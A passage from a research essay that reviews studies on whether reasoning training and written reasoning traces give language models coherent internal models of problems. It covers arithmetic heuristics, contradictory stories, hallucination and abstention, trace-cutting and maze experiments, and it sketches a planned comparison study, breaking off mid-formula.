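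The other is a shortcut that Gong and colleagues call option matching, in which a model compares the answer options with the story instead of working out the belief first. When they removed the options from HiToM, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B (with thinking on) improved markedly. The options don't affect what the characters believe, so this is a failure under an irrelevant edit. But removing the options might also have shortened the traces, so that more of them stayed within the limit. Repeating the test with a much higher limit would separate the two effects.

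Small differences in the table may be noise. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.694 on HiToM in the main comparison but 0.665 as the baseline in another experiment, and Qwen3-32B with thinking off scored 0.586 and 0.525.

### Adding numbers with many partial rules

Behavioural tests show that a model uses a shortcut, and interpretability research can sometimes show what rule the shortcut follows. The best-known case is arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-3-8B and three other pretrained models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of a model affect its answer, they replaced the activation of one part at a time with its activation on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed.

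A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, and the MLP layers in the upper half of the network then produce the answer there. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough for nearly all of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for all pairs of numbers and found simple patterns. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the model more likely to output numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a digit pattern or the size of one operand. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% fit a rule of this kind.

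Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. In a simplified example, one rule limits the result to numbers from 150 to 180, which leaves 31 candidates. A second rule requires the result to end in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. A third requires a remainder of 2 when the result is divided by 3, which leaves only 158. The researchers call such a set of rules a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with an algorithm like the column subtraction that children learn.

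The contrast may be too sharp. According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), neurons of this kind tend to belong to separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. For example, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 is in the hundreds circuit, and one for even results is in the units circuit. The rules could then be parts of a digit-by-digit procedure, much as Othello-GPT's local rules together compute a board. The paper examined only a few neurons and calls these results preliminary.

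Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, combined this method with irrelevant edits. They gave three base Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Llama-3-8B solved 75.4% of multiplications written as symbols, 96.9% as code and 65.3% as word problems. Yet a small set of neurons was important in all three formats.

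They then took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. That is plausible, but the copied activations come from layers where the answer is already forming, so copying them may just insert the answer into the failed run. The experiment shows that the formats share an output mechanism, but it provides less evidence about why the model failed to activate it.

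Neither study includes a reasoning model, and nobody seems to have published a full replication on a matched pair. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) has a suitable design. It examines how well the carries in addition problems can be read from hidden states at successive stages of post-training, and what the written steps contribute.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies a set of sparse-autoencoder features that support arithmetic. Removing them from a model trained by reinforcement learning lowered its accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing features related to format changed accuracy by less than a point. The base model has the same arithmetic features, but their activity fades as it writes, whereas the trained model keeps them active. This agrees with the idea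 that training teaches a model when to use what it already has. The result can't rule out new features, because the set was chosen partly for high activity in the base model's rare correct answers. Forcing the features to stay active in the base model also recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain, so something else must have changed too.

If reasoning training mostly leaves these rules in place, a reasoning model that answers immediately should get the same sums wrong as its base model. Writing out a reasoning trace could still prevent many of these errors, because it breaks a large sum into small ones that the rules handle well.

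### Stories that contradict themselves

A contradiction in a story tests whether a model keeps track of a situation that no formal rules describe. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2026), de Langis, Öncel and colleagues used 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from research on human readers. In one pair, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years in one story and never worries about her diet in the other. Both stories continue with the same sentence, in which she orders a cheeseburger and fries. The change to Mary's diet is a relevant edit because it turns that ordinary sentence into a contradiction.

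The researchers trained linear probes to distinguish the two versions, once at the end of the critical sentence and once at the end of the story. They also asked the models to rate each story's coherence and quality from 1 to 7. The table compares a distilled reasoning model with the instruction-tuned model from the same base.

| Accuracy in telling the stories apart | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
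|---|---|---|
| Probe at the critical sentence | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Probe at the end of the story | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Coherence ratings | 59.4% | 51.7% |
| Quality ratings | 59.5% | 47.0% |

Reasoning training made no visible difference to the hidden states at the critical sentence. It didn't help the model report the contradiction either, even though the model could write out its thoughts before rating the story. With 50 stories, the standard error of a probe's accuracy is 5 to 7 points, so the reasoning model's lower scores could be due to chance.

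De Langis and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning on. It rated coherent stories 1.18 points higher than contradictory ones, compared with 0.04 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They nevertheless conclude that reasoning doesn't substantially improve the ratings. The two models' similar accuracy, 73.7% and 72.0%, supports that conclusion. But the models aren't a matched pair, so neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning training. In its traces, Qwen3-8B sometimes flagged contradictions that weren't there, such as a man who goes for walks also doing workouts before and after them.

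The probes' success at the critical sentence may reflect a shortcut. A third version of each story keeps the passage about the vegetarian but explains that Joan overheard people talking about someone else and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. The cheeseburger is then surprising but not contradictory. Probes trained to separate these stories from the contradictory ones reached 58% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 41% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 48% for Qwen3-8B, where guessing gives 50%. The hidden states seem to encode that a sentence is unexpected, but much less clearly that it contradicts the story.

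All the models were also more sensitive to events that clash with a setting, such as rain in a desert, than to people who act against their character. Human readers spent about the same time on both kinds. A model can recognise rain in a desert as odd from general knowledge, but it can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from the story. The difference suggests that the models rely more on what usually happens than on an internal model of the particular story, but the comparison used only ten stories of one kind and fifteen of the other.

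### Knowing, guessing and abstaining

False answers to factual questions can increase for different reasons. A model may know less, it may guess more often when it doesn't know, or it may fail to recognise that a question has no answer. A single hallucination rate mixes these up. It helps to report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which add up to 100%, and to calculate:

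accuracy when answering = right / (right + wrong)

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested models with thinking off and on, without internet access. The table shows the results on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures. For GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, "off" means the minimal setting, which produced no reasoning tokens on average.

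| Model, thinking off → on | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% | 38% → 36% |
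| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% | 8% → 9% |

With thinking on, GPT-5 recalled more and made fewer mistakes. Qwen3-8B's wrong answers fell by 47 points, but only because it abstained on two thirds of the questions; it recalled no more than it did without thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered many more questions at nearly the same accuracy, so its right and wrong answers both increased. If we counted only wrong answers, Qwen3-8B's memory would seem to have improved the most.

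The models' abstention rates aren't directly comparable, because most of the models were told to answer only when sure. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 weren't given this instruction, because with it they refused more than 80% of questions.

Zhao and colleagues varied how long 14 models reasoned and found that longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most of them. It raised the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA by more than 15 percentage points in GPT-5 mini and by 25 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had abstained from at low reasoning effort. Where longer reasoning reduced wrong answers, as in Grok-3 mini, 93% of the eliminated wrong answers became abstentions.

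They also argue that long reasoning causes confirmation bias, in which a model makes up details to support an early guess. In gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers on SimpleQA, the final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. But high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably first appeared after about three times as many tokens. The percentages therefore don't show that the model settled on an answer sooner. The invented details in the traces are better evidence of confirmation bias.

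Thinking can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes trivia questions that Qwen3 models answered correctly with thinking off and wrongly with it on. The models evidently had the facts stored in their weights, but their reasoning led them to a different answer. Similarly, Qwen3-32B solved 97 of the hardest HiToM questions with thinking off. With thinking on, it solved only 58 of those, plus 49 that it had missed with thinking off.

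*HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' answers against worlds with a known state. Thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions that could be settled by reading the context carefully, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions that required predicting what would happen next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. Predicting what happens next is closer to using a world model, so these results suggest that more reasoning does not always make a model's picture of the world more accurate.

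### Do hallucinations fall without a trace?

Switching thinking on and off can't test this prediction, which calls for comparing a reasoning model in the no-trace condition with its non-reasoning counterpart.

Comparisons between the two kinds of model give the prediction little support, though they don't isolate the effect of the weights. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists several studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning ones, or were worse at declining questions that have no answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models on prompts about things that don't exist. Reasoning models abstained more often when asked whether the thing existed, but did much worse on other kinds of prompt, which assumed that it did. Giving the models more room to reason didn't raise the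 rate, so trace length can't be the whole explanation.

There are two reasons to doubt that the prediction holds in general. First, nobody can deduce an obscure birthday from general principles, and Zhao and colleagues point out that a trace can't add information about such facts because it only processes what the weights already contain. Second, the rewards in reinforcement learning on mathematics contain no information about birthdays. This training could correct inconsistent beliefs that affect the answers to its problems, but it has no direct way to correct the rest.

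The other reason is that rewards for right answers can encourage guessing. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, with one lucky guess, four wrong guesses and three abstentions. The table shows the advantage A that GRPO assigns under two reward rules.

| Attempt | 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 1 if right, −1 if wrong, 0 for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Right guess | +2.65 | +1.98 |
| Wrong guess | −0.38 | −0.90 |
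| Abstention | −0.38 | +0.54 |

Training under the first rule discourages abstentions as much as wrong guesses and strongly reinforces a lucky guess, while training under the second reinforces abstentions. Developers also train models to abstain in other ways, which may be one reason the models in the SimpleQA comparison behave so differently.

A proper test would give Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B the same factual questions and allow only short answers. Each model would answer every question twice, once with the option to abstain and once without. The forced answers would show whether training changed what a model can recall from its weights, and the difference between the two conditions would show whether training changed how readily it guesses.

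### Which shortcuts reasoning training reduces

Reasoning models seem to have overcome some shortcuts, such as trusting a misleading label, that fail once a model works through the details of a prompt. The clearest evidence comes from switching thinking on and off, so at least part of the improvement comes from the reasoning trace. Training helps much less when the trace starts from a familiar pattern. Claude went through the flower story step by step and still gave the standard answer, and o3-mini became more likely to assume a false belief the longer it reasoned.

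Reasoning training probably also preserves the rules a model uses for single arithmetic steps, although there is no direct comparison yet. Thinking helps some models recall more facts, but often it mainly changes how readily they guess. No result so far shows that reasoning training makes a model's immediate answers more truthful.

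## Testing whether the reasoning trace carries the world model

A reasoning model may keep most of its representation of a problem in the text it writes. If so, damaging that text should make the representation worse. An experimenter can cut a trace short and ask for an answer, replace the trace with other text, or insert a false statement and check whether the answer matches that statement or the facts. These tests don't require reading hidden states, but the experimenter must be able to have the model continue from an edited trace, which in practice means using an open-weight model.

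### Cutting and replacing traces

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues ran the first two tests on three Qwen3 models and two open-weight OpenAI models in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026). Each model wrote a full trace for a multiple-choice question. Ballon and colleagues then gave the model the first tenth of its trace, the first two tenths, and so on. Each time, they closed the trace and recorded the probability of each answer letter as the next token.

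On GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%, the models scored 30.8% to 42.3% with no trace and 49.0% to 73.1% with the full trace. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions with up to ten options each, scores rose from 40.4–50.4% to 61.1–79.4%. The researchers then replaced the trace with other texts of the same length to find out what in it was responsible for the gains.

| Text given to the model | What it shares with the original trace | Change from no trace, in percentage points |
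|---|---|---|
| Original trace | Everything | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | Vocabulary and length | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| A trace for another question | Style and length | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Random tokens | Length | −3.9 to +4.2 |

Most of the gain therefore depends on the trace's content about the question. A trace from another question sometimes made performance noticeably worse, possibly because it supported an answer letter that was wrong for this question. The small gain from shuffled tokens may come from words that still indicate the right option.

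But a trace can contain the right answer without describing a coherent situation. Accuracy rose fastest in the last 40% of the trace, where a model is most likely to have written its conclusion. A stricter test would be to ask a new question about the same situation. After a model works out who lives in house 1 of a ZebraPuzzle, the experimenter could cut off the trace and ask who lives in house 3. The trace should help with both questions if it carries a model of the whole street, but only with the first if it just leads to a single answer.

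Longer traces also raised the models' confidence about as much on wrong answers as on right ones. On GPQA Diamond, the models answered 7% to 11% of questions correctly without a trace but incorrectly with the full trace.

### The case against reading traces as reasoning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should stop treating traces as a record of thinking. They accept that traces improve answers. But training usually rewards only the answer, so nothing forces the words to mean to the model what they mean to a reader, and any match between the two may be accidental. They suggest that a trace may work as an addition to the prompt, PA, which the model has learned to write because it makes a right solution to a task T more likely:

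P(model solves T, given T and PA) > P(model solves T, given T alone)

This inequality does not require PA to be readable. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati compares the process to mumbling words to jog your memory.

Their claim that "aha" can't mark a change in the model's internal state seems too strong. They argue that the model has no such state and that its next step differs only by one extra token in the text, but later steps also draw on the hidden states of earlier tokens. The vector that Ward and colleagues used to trigger "wait" came from hidden states about ten tokens before the model backtracked, so something relevant is evidently present before the word appears, even if its meaning is unclear.

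### Mazes with the wrong traces

Their main evidence comes from mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a 30×30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores the cell with the lowest value of:

f = g + h

Here g is the number of steps from the start, and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A cell that is four steps from the start, and three columns and two rows from the goal, has f = 4 + (3 + 2) = 9. For each cell that A* adds to its list or finishes exploring, the trace records the coordinates, g and h. A program can check every line of such a trace, but could hardly do the same for pages of ordinary English.

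For the main experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues made a second version of the training data with the same mazes and correct paths, but paired each maze with the trace of a different maze. The table shows how often the trained models found a valid path. Each model had about 380 million weights and was trained on 500,000 examples.

| Training mazes and traces | Mazes without loops | Mazes without loops, long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
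|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops, no traces | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Without loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Without loops, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they had to solve, yet they did about as well as the others or better. Repeating the random-wall runs from different starting weights gave the same pattern.

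This is good evidence that a trace can help without meaning anything. It also counts against the idea that the text carries the world model, at least in these networks, because a swapped trace contains no information about the maze in the prompt. A model that writes such a trace and then finds the path must work out the path in its hidden states.

The extra tokens may help by giving the model more hidden states to compute with before it commits to a path. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable trace. Random tokens didn't help the models that Ballon and colleagues tested, and dots didn't improve the probes in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A model can probably use filler only after training with it.

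The results from partly swapped data fit this explanation. Accuracy fell when some of the training traces were swapped, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. A model can learn to ignore the contents of the traces if all of them are irrelevant, but if only half are, it has to distinguish the traces it can rely on from those it can't.

### How far the maze results go

Kambhampati and colleagues also describe a "loose correlation" between valid traces and correct paths in models trained on correct traces. The measure is very strict, because one wrong operation invalidates a whole trace. On the hardest mazes in one experiment, only 51.8% of correct paths came with a valid trace. The A* traces for those mazes have 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, or roughly 850 operations, so an error rate below one in a thousand operations would be enough to produce that figure.

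The error counts in *Beyond Semantics* suggest a fairly strong association between error-free traces and correct paths. Pooled over five kinds of test maze, the counts for the model trained on random walls imply that at least 83% of the traces that broke no search rule led to a correct path, compared with at most about 27% of the readable traces with an error. Hard mazes probably cause errors in both the trace and the path, so this association doesn't show that the path depends on the trace. In 6.7% of all outputs, the model searched soundly but then wrote a different path from the one it had found.

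Valmeekam and colleagues trained this model further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rewarding correct answers. On mazes with random walls, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on mazes without loops, that share stayed near 97% on mazes of that kind. Rewarding answers can therefore weaken the link between correct answers and valid traces, but it doesn't always.

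It is unclear how much of this applies to large pretrained models. The small networks started from random weights, with no earlier training on language or mazes. A pretrained model has already learned to use the meaning of earlier text to predict later text. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base, using 50,000 loop-free mazes and traces written in structured English.

| Further training | Mazes without loops | Mazes without loops, long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
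|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| No traces | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The researchers consider these results largely consistent with the first experiment, because training on swapped traces greatly improved on the base model. But training without traces did as well or better in every column except the last, where both scores are close to zero, so the swapped traces seem to have contributed nothing. The meaning of the trace did sometimes matter a great deal in this pretrained model. Correct traces raised accuracy to 99.3% on mazes with long corridors, though they did worse than no traces on caves.

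Other results on pretrained models are more favourable to Kambhampati and colleagues, who report that Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on question answering did better when the training examples had incorrect intermediate steps than when the steps were correct. The final answers in the examples were correct in both cases. This is less surprising than it would be for a long calculation, because many of the questions may not need the steps.

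The results of the maze experiments and those of Ballon and colleagues are compatible because the experiments test different things. Training on swapped traces shows that a network can learn to do without a meaningful trace. Swapping a trace at test time shows whether an already trained model relies on the trace's meaning, and the Qwen3 and gpt-oss models apparently do. Test-time swaps are more relevant to the question about existing reasoning models.

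### When the text and the hidden states disagree

Probes can't easily separate what a model tracks internally from what it has just written, so tests are more informative when the text is wrong. For example, an experimenter could take a Blocksworld trace that records the red block as being on the blue one and change this to "the red block is on the table". If the model then tries to pick up the blue block, it is relying on the edited text. If it first removes the red block, it has kept track of the true state elsewhere, and a probe could check whether the hidden states still encode that state.

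The small automaton models of Zhang and colleagues relied almost entirely on the latest written state, unless their training had included false states. The closest evidence for larger models comes from Ballon and colleagues. They took part of a reasoning trace that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave it to a second, usually stronger, model. The table shows what the second model did on GPQA Diamond, with the range across pairs of models.

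| Share of the trace given | Second model must | Right answer | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Answer at once | 20.8–34.1% | 27.5–50.7% |
| 20% | Continue reasoning | 42.9–68.1% | 15.3–33.2% |
| 80% | Answer at once | 16.4–24.6% | 50.2–66.1% |
| 80% | Continue reasoning | 25.5–50.3% | 30.1–56.8% |

Models repeated the mistake more often when they received more of the faulty trace. Part of this may be because the questions are hard, and the second model might have made the same mistake without the trace. Testing it on the same questions with no trace would provide a baseline. Models often corrected a faulty trace when they had room to continue writing, but rarely when they answered immediately. This benefit of continuing is clearer because the comparison uses the same models and questions.

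### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model may also settle on an answer first and then write reasoning that leads to it. The trace would then seem to produce a coherent world model while contributing little to it. Using probes, Han and colleagues could read the final answer ahead of time in one Qwen model but barely in another, so their evidence on whether this happens is mixed.

Other work suggests that models write many more reasoning steps than they need. In a 2025 study of open-weight reasoning models, reported by Quanta Magazine, 30% to 60% of the steps had very little effect on the answers to mathematics questions. This could mean that the model had already reached its answer before writing those steps, but steps that only repeat or check earlier results would also have little effect.

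Early decisions can't explain every answer. In Ballon and colleagues' results, at least 7% of GPQA Diamond answers went from right to wrong over the trace, yet accuracy rose by at least 18 points. So at least 25% must have gone from wrong to right, which means the trace changed the answers to about a third of the questions or more. On the rest, a model may have known the answer all along, or guessed and then confirmed the guess.

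### Written reasoning can also be incoherent

Relying on a written model of the problem helps only if that model is good. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to draw objects with keyboard characters and to simulate simple physical situations. In its traces, DeepSeek-R1 identified the important parts of an object or situation but failed to combine them properly or improve its drafts step by step. It relied heavily on symbols and mathematics even where a person would picture the scene. Drawing with characters is hard even with a good representation of the object, so a bad drawing doesn't prove that DeepSeek-R1 lacked one.

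Marjanović and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 often returned to problem formulations it had already considered, and that each problem had an optimal range of trace lengths, beyond which accuracy fell. The model sometimes produced nonsense in very long contexts, including its own traces. A trace can hold more than the hidden states for a single token, but the model still has to find the relevant parts and detect conflicts between them.

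### Whether conflict in a trace counts against coherence

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, view conflict much more favourably. They argue that reasoning models solve problems partly by simulating a discussion between perspectives. They used another language model to mark questions and answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives and reconciliations in traces for 8,262 problems. After correction for trace length, traces from QwQ-32B were 29 percentage points more likely to contain a conflict and 34 points more likely to contain a reconciliation than those from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

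Researchers steered R1-Distill-Llama-8B with a sparse-autoencoder feature that is active on expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. On 1,024 Countdown problems, adding the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. It also produced more conflict and reconciliation, and much more checking of results.

Kambhampati and colleagues object that analyses of this kind are often qualitative and fail to connect a trace's content with the final result. The steering experiment answers part of that objection, because it changes the model and measures accuracy. But it doesn't show that conflict caused the improvement from positive steering. Steering in the opposite direction removed about 1.3 conflicts per trace, more than the 1.1 that positive steering added, yet accuracy fell only to 23.8%. If conflict were the main cause, removing it should have lowered accuracy more. In the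 steering study's own statistical model, checking and three similar strategies account for only about a fifth of the improvement.

Even so, conflicting statements in a trace shouldn't automatically count as incoherence. A trace for the seating puzzle could suppose that A is in seat 1, find that this breaks a condition, and put B there instead. These placements can't both be right, but the trace never asserts both at once.

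A tester should therefore look at what the trace still maintains at the end:

1. List every statement in the trace about who sits where.
2. Remove those that the trace introduces only as suppositions or later withdraws.
3. Check with a program whether at least one arrangement satisfies all the remaining statements and the conditions of the puzzle.
4. Check whether the final answer agrees with that arrangement.

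A trace could pass this test with ten conflicts or fail it with none. One could also estimate the probability of "A is in seat 1" from the hidden states at several points in the trace. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 after the model rejects the proposal would be a sensible revision. If the probability stayed at 0.8 while that of "B is in seat 1" also rose to 0.8, the conflict would be resolved in the text but not in the hidden states.

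### Coherence of the model and its trace together

A model and its trace can be coherent together even if the model alone is not, just as someone who can't keep a chess position in their head can still play a consistent game with a board in front of them. The results from Ballon and colleagues suggest that existing reasoning models use the content of their traces, so the traces probably carry a substantial part of their information about a particular problem. The swapped mazes show that a trace can also help in other ways, so each model and task needs its own test.

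Coherence of this kind usually lasts only as long as the trace. In a new conversation, the model has to rebuild its picture of the problem from a new description, and the two pictures may not match. For example, QwQ-32B's success on the renamed Blocksworld puzzles depended heavily on the names, even though it wrote long traces. A tester should therefore check each trace for contradictions and also compare the final written states across several descriptions of the same problem.

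Outsiders can't run most of these tests on the leading commercial models because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw traces, and a summary may be tidier than the text the model used. In Quanta Magazine, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI cites the released reasoning behind a mathematical proof as evidence that the model reasons as a person would. But OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so readers can check its mathematics but not whether the original trace was coherent.

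## A full comparison worked through with numbers

A small team can run most of these tests on open-weight models. Combining them in one study takes planning, because a team that tries enough models, tasks and measures will probably find some difference by chance.

### The models

The Olmo 3 family from the Allen Institute for AI suits a small team. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two models trained from the same base model, which has 7 billion weights. RL-Zero-Math comes from reinforcement learning on about 13,300 mathematics problems, without first being trained to imitate reasoning traces. Think SFT comes from distillation on about 2.3 million examples, many with traces by QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1. The training data are public, so the team can check whether they contain its test puzzles.

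The Olmo 3 family has two drawbacks. The base model saw some reasoning traces late in pretraining, so the study can only measure what further reasoning training adds. The family also lacks a clean instruction-tuned control, because Ettinger and colleagues started training Olmo 3 Instruct from Think SFT. The team would have to make its own control by fine-tuning the base model on problems with short answers and no reasoning traces.

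Comparing the two descendants with each other wouldn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the amount and subjects of their training also differ. The same is true of QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

A team with more computing power could repeat the study with Qwen2.5-32B, its instruction-tuned version, DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B for reinforcement learning, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B for distillation. DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B averages 93.6% on three mathematics benchmarks in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

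### The domains and measures

Both domains can have the same simple structure, in which six things go into six places and there are 720 possible arrangements:

- **Number puzzles** are close to the training problems. Six letters stand for the numbers 1 to 6, with clues such as "a + b = 11" and "c = 2d". The model has to say which letter is 4.
- **Seating puzzles** are outside mathematics and code. Six people sit in a row, with clues such as "Ada sits directly left of Ben". The model has to say who is in seat 4.

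A short program can check that each puzzle has exactly one solution. The team writes every puzzle in two versions, with the same names but different clues that lead to the same arrangement. One measure of each kind is enough:

| Measure | What the team records | Score of an uninformative model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Share of the six places that linear probes read correctly | 17% |
| Consistency | Similarity of hidden states for the same arrangement, minus similarity for different arrangements | 0 |
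| Use | Share of answers that change as expected when steering swaps two people, minus the share with a random vector | 0 |
| Answers | Share of puzzles where the model answers both versions correctly | 17% at most |

The team trains the probes on separate puzzles and reads the hidden states at the last token before the answer.

### The hypothesis

Two descendants, two domains and four measures give 16 comparisons with the base model in the no-trace condition alone. If training had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. The team should therefore choose one main comparison before it sees any results. For example, it could predict that RL-Zero-Math, without a trace, will answer both versions of a seating puzzle correctly at least 5 percentage points more often than the base model.

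It should also decide in advance what would count against the prediction. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two models are equal, since the study may have been too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by fixing bounds in advance, within which a difference counts as negligible. Here the rule could be:

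- If the whole 95% confidence interval is above 5 points, training improved the no-trace answers enough to matter.
- If it lies entirely between −5 and 5 points, training changed them little.
- If it crosses 5 points, the result is undecided.

An interval that reaches below −5 points would raise a different question, whether training made immediate answers worse.

### The grid of weights and traces

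To separate the effect of the weights from that of the trace, the team gives each model the same traces and compares the results. The figures in this grid are invented, and each is the percentage of seating puzzles where the model answers both versions correctly.

| Weights | No trace | Reading the base model's trace | Reading RL-Zero-Math's trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 68 | 84 |
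| RL-Zero-Math | 63 | 70 | 86 |

From the base model without a trace to RL-Zero-Math with its own trace, the score rises by 26 points. There are two ways to split this:

weights first: (63 − 60) + (86 − 63) = 3 + 23

trace first: (84 − 60) + (86 − 84) = 24 + 2

The weights therefore account for 2 to 3 points and the trace for 23 to 24. In the middle column, the base model gains 8 points from its own trace and another 16 from RL-Zero-Math's better one. Those 16 points also result from training, since RL-Zero-Math's weights had to change before it could write the better trace. But the base model can use that trace almost as well without those changes.

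The gain doesn't always split this cleanly between the weights and the trace. Suppose the base model scored 60 without a trace and 64 with RL-Zero-Math's trace, while RL-Zero-Math scored 61 and 86. Switching from the base model's weights to RL-Zero-Math's would then add 1 point without the trace and 22 with it. Training might have taught RL-Zero-Math to use such traces, or the traces might be unfamiliar text for the base model.

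In every cell, the team closes the trace and requires a name at once so that the base model can't continue the reasoning itself. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave weaker models growing portions of a stronger model's trace and compared requiring an immediate answer with letting them continue reasoning. On competition mathematics, when the weaker models had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the trace had stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before that point.

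Results on logic puzzles are less extreme. On ZebraLogic, which has puzzles much like ZebraPuzzle, 40.1% of first correct forced answers came before the complete solution appeared in the trace. But by the time of the first correct answer, the trace contained 82.8% of the solution's parts on average. A base model that scores 84 may therefore have copied a name from the trace without representing the whole arrangement.

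To check for copying, the team can write a program that finds the name the trace last assigns to seat 4. If the program also scores about 84, copying is enough to explain the result. The team can also ask the model a question whose answer isn't in the trace, such as who would sit next to Carl if Ada and Ben changed places.

When Cheng and colleagues gave weaker models complete traces, those models came within 3.63 points of the stronger ones on ZebraLogic on average, although one of them solved only 8% of the puzzles with its own reasoning. The invented figure of 84 is therefore plausible. But they tested only reasoning models, so a base model might benefit less.

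### How many puzzles

The sample size depends mainly on the smallest difference the team wants to detect. If two models answer shares p₁ and p₂ of the puzzles correctly, the number of independent puzzles for each model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To tell 0.50 from 0.60, the team needs 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 puzzles.

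Pairing reduces this number. If both models answer the same puzzles and tend to find the same ones hard, much of the variation cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula that takes this into account. With a correlation r between the two models' scores, the term in square brackets becomes smaller by:

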